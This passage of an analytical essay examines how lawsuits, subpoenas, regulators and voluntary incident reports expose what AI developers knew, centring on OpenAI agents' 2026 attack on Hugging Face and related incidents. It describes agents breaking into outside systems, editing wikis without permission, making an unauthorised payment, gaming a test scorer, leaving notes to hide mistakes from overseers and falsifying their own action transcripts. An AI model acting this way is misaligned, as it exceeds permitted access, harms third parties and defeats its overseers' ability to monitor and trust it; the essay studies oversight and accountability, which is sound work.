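In the private suits, users' families often have the conversations with the chatbot, an advantage that the climate plaintiffs lacked. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August after finding his exchanges with ChatGPT on his phone. The exchanges can show what the chatbot wrote, but to prove that the company knew of the danger, the family also needs test results and staff messages, which only OpenAI holds.

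New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 for a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). It covers product road maps and material from testing and safety teams, according to Hoodline (2026). The states also asked about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by theinnovationattorney, recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, four days after release, because it endorsed users' harmful and delusional statements.

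OpenAI has publicly admitted the fault, so the states can ask the harder question of what its staff knew before the release. The company told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

Eight attorneys general went further on 14 October and sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They represent Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then misleading the public about its dangers. OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

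These are mostly consumer protection cases, like the one Massachusetts brought against ExxonMobil. Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI shows the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge may well reject that request as beyond the scope of a consumer law. If the request survives, the states will have a good argument for demanding OpenAI's alignment research, which lawyers for a harmed user would struggle to get.

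### California's count of more than 80

California's lawsuit most closely fits the public's question because it concerns what happens when OpenAI tests its most capable models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. He sued on 16 November, claiming that the company had misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance.

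During the California Attorney General's investigation, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, so the investigation has already revealed more than 50 that outsiders hadn't heard about.

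The gap may be less alarming than it looks, because incidents can vary widely in severity. An agent that briefly reaches a website it was supposed to avoid and one that breaks into a hospital's records could each count as one incident, and OpenAI might reasonably publish only the serious ones. But nobody outside the company can check whether the unpublished incidents are minor without descriptions of them, which Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide.

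He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is one side's account, written to persuade a judge. If it is accurate, the state sued with little internal evidence. The complaint quotes a warning from current and former employees about losing control of AI. By contrast, New York had collected documents from ExxonMobil for almost three years before it sued.

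California can now use discovery. To prove that OpenAI broke its own safety policies, as the complaint alleges, the state's lawyers will need the policies, the monitoring records and staff messages about them. The two employees whose warnings The New York Times reported in September would be obvious witnesses.

The penalties alone are unlikely to worry OpenAI. The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be at most $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted each customer who saw misleading statements. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

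### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several developers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described reports on 2 October that the investigation was likely to escalate. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

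This investigation could let officials compare how rival developers handled similar problems, which a lawsuit against one company can't easily do. But the public may see little of the evidence. Under federal law, material that the FTC obtains by compulsory demand is generally exempt from public records requests, and the agency can close an investigation without suing anyone. Unless it sues or publishes a report, reporters would again have to rely on a leak.

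### What can keep the records closed

AI developers have a stronger argument for secrecy than Exxon had for its old climate memos. A document about a current model may contain methods that competitors would pay for, or a description of how an agent escaped that would help someone attack another system. Courts can restrict the most sensitive parts to lawyers and approved experts, which helps the plaintiffs but prevents the public from seeing those parts.

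Companies also use the trade secrets argument against disclosure laws. Musk's xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

Users' privacy is a newer obstacle. Chat logs may be the best evidence of what a model did, but they also contain details of people's illnesses, debts and affairs. In The New York Times's copyright suit, OpenAI fought an order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, arguing that nearly all of them were irrelevant. A judge upheld the order in January 2026. The newspaper's lawyers can study the logs for that lawsuit, but its reporters can't use them for a story about dangerous advice from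 a chatbot.

Privilege can protect an internal investigation run by lawyers. After Altman returned, a committee of OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his removal. The company published a short summary in March 2024 but not the evidence behind it. Developers have good reasons to involve lawyers after a serious incident, but Minnesota's courts found that cigarette companies had used lawyers to hide ordinary research. A judge may have to decide whether an AI developer involved lawyers in its incident reports for good reason or to hide the contents.

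Protective orders cover much of the rest. Near the end of Sutskever's deposition, one of Musk's lawyers withdrew a question after OpenAI's lawyer objected that it broke the protective order. The public transcript doesn't include the question.

OpenAI's terms of use require most American users to take disputes to arbitration, a private process in which the parties usually exchange fewer documents than in court. In September 2025, a mother told a Senate committee that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had tried to use such a clause against her family, relying on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15. An attorney general never agreed to those terms and can sue in open court, so the state cases are a more promising source of records.

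A settlement can end even a strong case. In May 2025 a judge allowed much of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son to go ahead. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so Character.AI's staff will not have to explain at that trial what they knew. Attorneys general can settle too. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) compares the states' suits with state claims against Facebook that ended in a $16.7 billion settlement. Minnesota made the cigarette companies open their files as a condition of settling, and the states suing OpenAI could ask for the same.

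## AI developers: their own reports and outside investigators

Some of the most detailed evidence about AI developers comes from the developers themselves. They publish safety assessments of new models, and in summer and autumn 2026 they published several accounts of tests that had gone wrong. Some also let outside evaluators study a model or an incident and report on it. METR, the nonprofit that examined the attack on Hugging Face, published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and a review of part of an Anthropic risk report on 20 October. By June, METR's public catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had clearly acted against their users' intentions.

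The reporters who investigated Exxon had its scientific papers, but no reports by the company on its own conduct. Such reports are most convincing when a company discloses a problem before anyone else finds it, and when outsiders can check what it says.

| Incident in 2026 | Who told the public first | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | The victim, on 16 July | Separate reports by the victim, OpenAI and METR |
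| Agents' posts on a German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters, in early September | The posts |
| 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page | Apparently OpenAI, from 16 September | OpenAI's summaries |
| Four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models | Anthropic, from 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic's own assessment |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

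In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI later stressed that it had disclosed the incident "the very next day". That is true counting from 20 July, but the attack had ended a week earlier.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August also lists earlier warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the test the agents were taking, and the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal system. The responders took the system offline, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier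 response.

The company's first explanation also needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its agents had broken in to get the solutions to a test, and described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it added that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI may well have believed its first account, but outsiders relying on it alone would have misunderstood why the agents broke in.

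Hugging Face published its own 23-page report on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive had asked for details of the attack to be released so that others could study them (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found Hugging Face's report more technical than OpenAI's. Hugging Face included evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

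Outside investigators have a big advantage when the victim has its own records. The residents of Boulder can measure the damage from a warmer climate, but they have no logs of what Exxon's managers were doing. Hugging Face had logs of what OpenAI's agents had done to it, so OpenAI could not have controlled the whole account of what happened even if it had wanted to.

### The German wiki

In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and shared their report with Reuters. OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own. Its leaders had known for weeks and said nothing, according to Reuters reporting summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and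 promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI replied that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack. It had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described publicly. That may explain why it published no separate report, but not why it didn't contact the people affected. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

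Von Arx and Byrd worked much as Banerjee had when she searched a congressional hearing for Exxon's name. They needed no leak because the evidence was on a public website. Their method has a similar limit. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, but could seldom tell which company's agents had written the posts. The developers hold the records that could show this.

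### OpenAI's 19 cases and the Medicare portal

The wiki story pushed OpenAI to disclose misbehaviour by its models more regularly. On 16 September it published a framework for doing so, along with six reports. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one of the six cases, a model had left itself notes to conceal mistakes from the people overseeing it.

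OpenAI also said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. That admission is more useful than the internal ones Exxon's critics spent decades looking for.

By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. OpenAI published the latest within ten days, but took much longer to publish most of the others. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the four newest entries all concerned incidents from June, and that OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June. OpenAI found out in September and told the public in mid-October,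 nearly sixteen weeks after the payment.

Discovering cases late is more excusable than concealing them, but it also suggests that the count may be incomplete. OpenAI can report only the cases its monitoring catches, and it chooses which of those to publish. The framework is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary scheme would be enough. California's investigators later learned of many more losses of control.

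An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

One case on OpenAI's page looks similar. In June, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the website in its report and didn't immediately answer when Fortune asked which one it was. Without the name, outsiders can't tell whether the two accounts describe the same incident, and they can't ask the website's owner what is in its records.

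### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic began disclosing its own incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement. By 9 September it had described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly but had not tried to hide what they did.

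As far as the public record shows, no reporter forced these disclosures. But Anthropic was judging its own product when it found no concealment, and outsiders would need the full logs to test that finding. METR's October review didn't test it, because it covered a section of a different document, Anthropic's August risk report.

Outsiders are in a stronger position when they run the test themselves, because they don't have to ask a company which records they may see. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported incidents from its own cybersecurity testing. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events (separate from OpenAI's 19 cases), of which two involved an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's.

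### METR's six days at OpenAI

On 28 July, METR published a list of the questions an independent investigation of an AI incident should answer. It also called on developers to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack. Six of them closely matched questions on METR's list. OpenAI had requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

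Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

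OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts at first. When METR noted in a draft that its data was incomplete, the company invited the team back and gave it a much larger set. To test whether the new set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Readers of Exxon's papers in Texas could not check in this way how much of the record they had.

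The agreement also excluded a good deal. METR did not examine:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how far the agents had got into its own systems
- how OpenAI had investigated the attack and what it planned to change

The first two items were on the list METR had published the day before the agreement. The last two matter most for judging the company rather than its models.

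OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, and its openness about this pressure is a point in its favour. But a lawyer taking a deposition wouldn't face the same pressure, because the lawyer doesn't depend on the company for future access.

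The agents had experimented with falsifying the transcripts of their own actions, a problem Exxon's memos never had. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The false entries it found were all small and easy to spot. METR saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite their records afterwards, but could not rule it out. The transcripts were also so long that METR relied heavily on AI to read them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

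### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation.

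The deadlines start only once a company knows about an incident, so a 72-hour rule would not have required OpenAI to report the June cases before it discovered them in September.

SB 53's definition is a bigger limit. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. The European Union's code of practice has a similar gap. It sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web noted that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category.

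SB 53 exempts incident reports made to the state from public records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. A reporter may learn from the summary that several incidents happened, but not which company was involved.

Illinois will go further and, from 2028, become the first state to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with a legal right to the records could look at what METR's agreement left out. How useful the audits are will depend on who picks the auditor and what the auditor has to publish. Auditors can also get confused, as ExxonMobil's did over its two carbon costs.

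### Who accepted the risk

The reports published so far are much better on what the models did than on what managers decided. OpenAI's technical report describes its staff by role. It says that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test on 27 June, but not who they were or whether anyone senior agreed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July incident had not grasped the importance of the message board that another team had seen in May. It does not explain why the warning failed to reach them, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had responded.

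OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on deciding whether to accept a risk and on who is responsible for managing it. Such a document can show how the company is supposed to make decisions, but not who decided in June to keep testing. The best public evidence on that kind of choice is still the executives' messages about monitoring, which The New York Times saw.

Better templates for incident reports may not fix this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that investigators look for three kinds of cause: the system (such as its training data), the context (such as a malicious instruction), and the agent's own reasoning (such as a misunderstood request). It also sensibly recommends that developers keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. But investigators using those three categories could easily miss an executive's decision to test a model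 before the monitoring was ready.

### The case for voluntary reports

OpenAI and METR together published 128 pages about six weeks after the attack ended. Defenders of voluntary reporting can point out that discovery has never produced anything that fast. Massachusetts took ten years to put some of its evidence against ExxonMobil in a public court file. A report published within weeks can help other companies protect themselves from the same kind of attack. After ten years, it would mostly be useful to historians and juries.

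Voluntary reports can also include material that a lawyer might never think to request. METR quoted agents' private reasoning as they decided to join the attack. In a lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have fought to keep those transcripts confidential as trade secrets. Developers will also disclose less if every disclosure leads to a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, so another company's lawyers now have a reason to recommend a shorter report.

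This is a strong argument for protecting honest reporting, and the voluntary reports probably reveal more about the models' behaviour than discovery would. The argument is weaker for the company's behaviour. OpenAI spoke about Hugging Face and the wiki only after others had, and it might have published far less if the victim and the researchers had kept quiet.

A voluntary report also makes court discovery easier, so the two are only partly alternatives. OpenAI has now told California's lawyers that an alert on 27 June led its staff to a test they chose not to stop, and the lawyers can ask for that day's messages.
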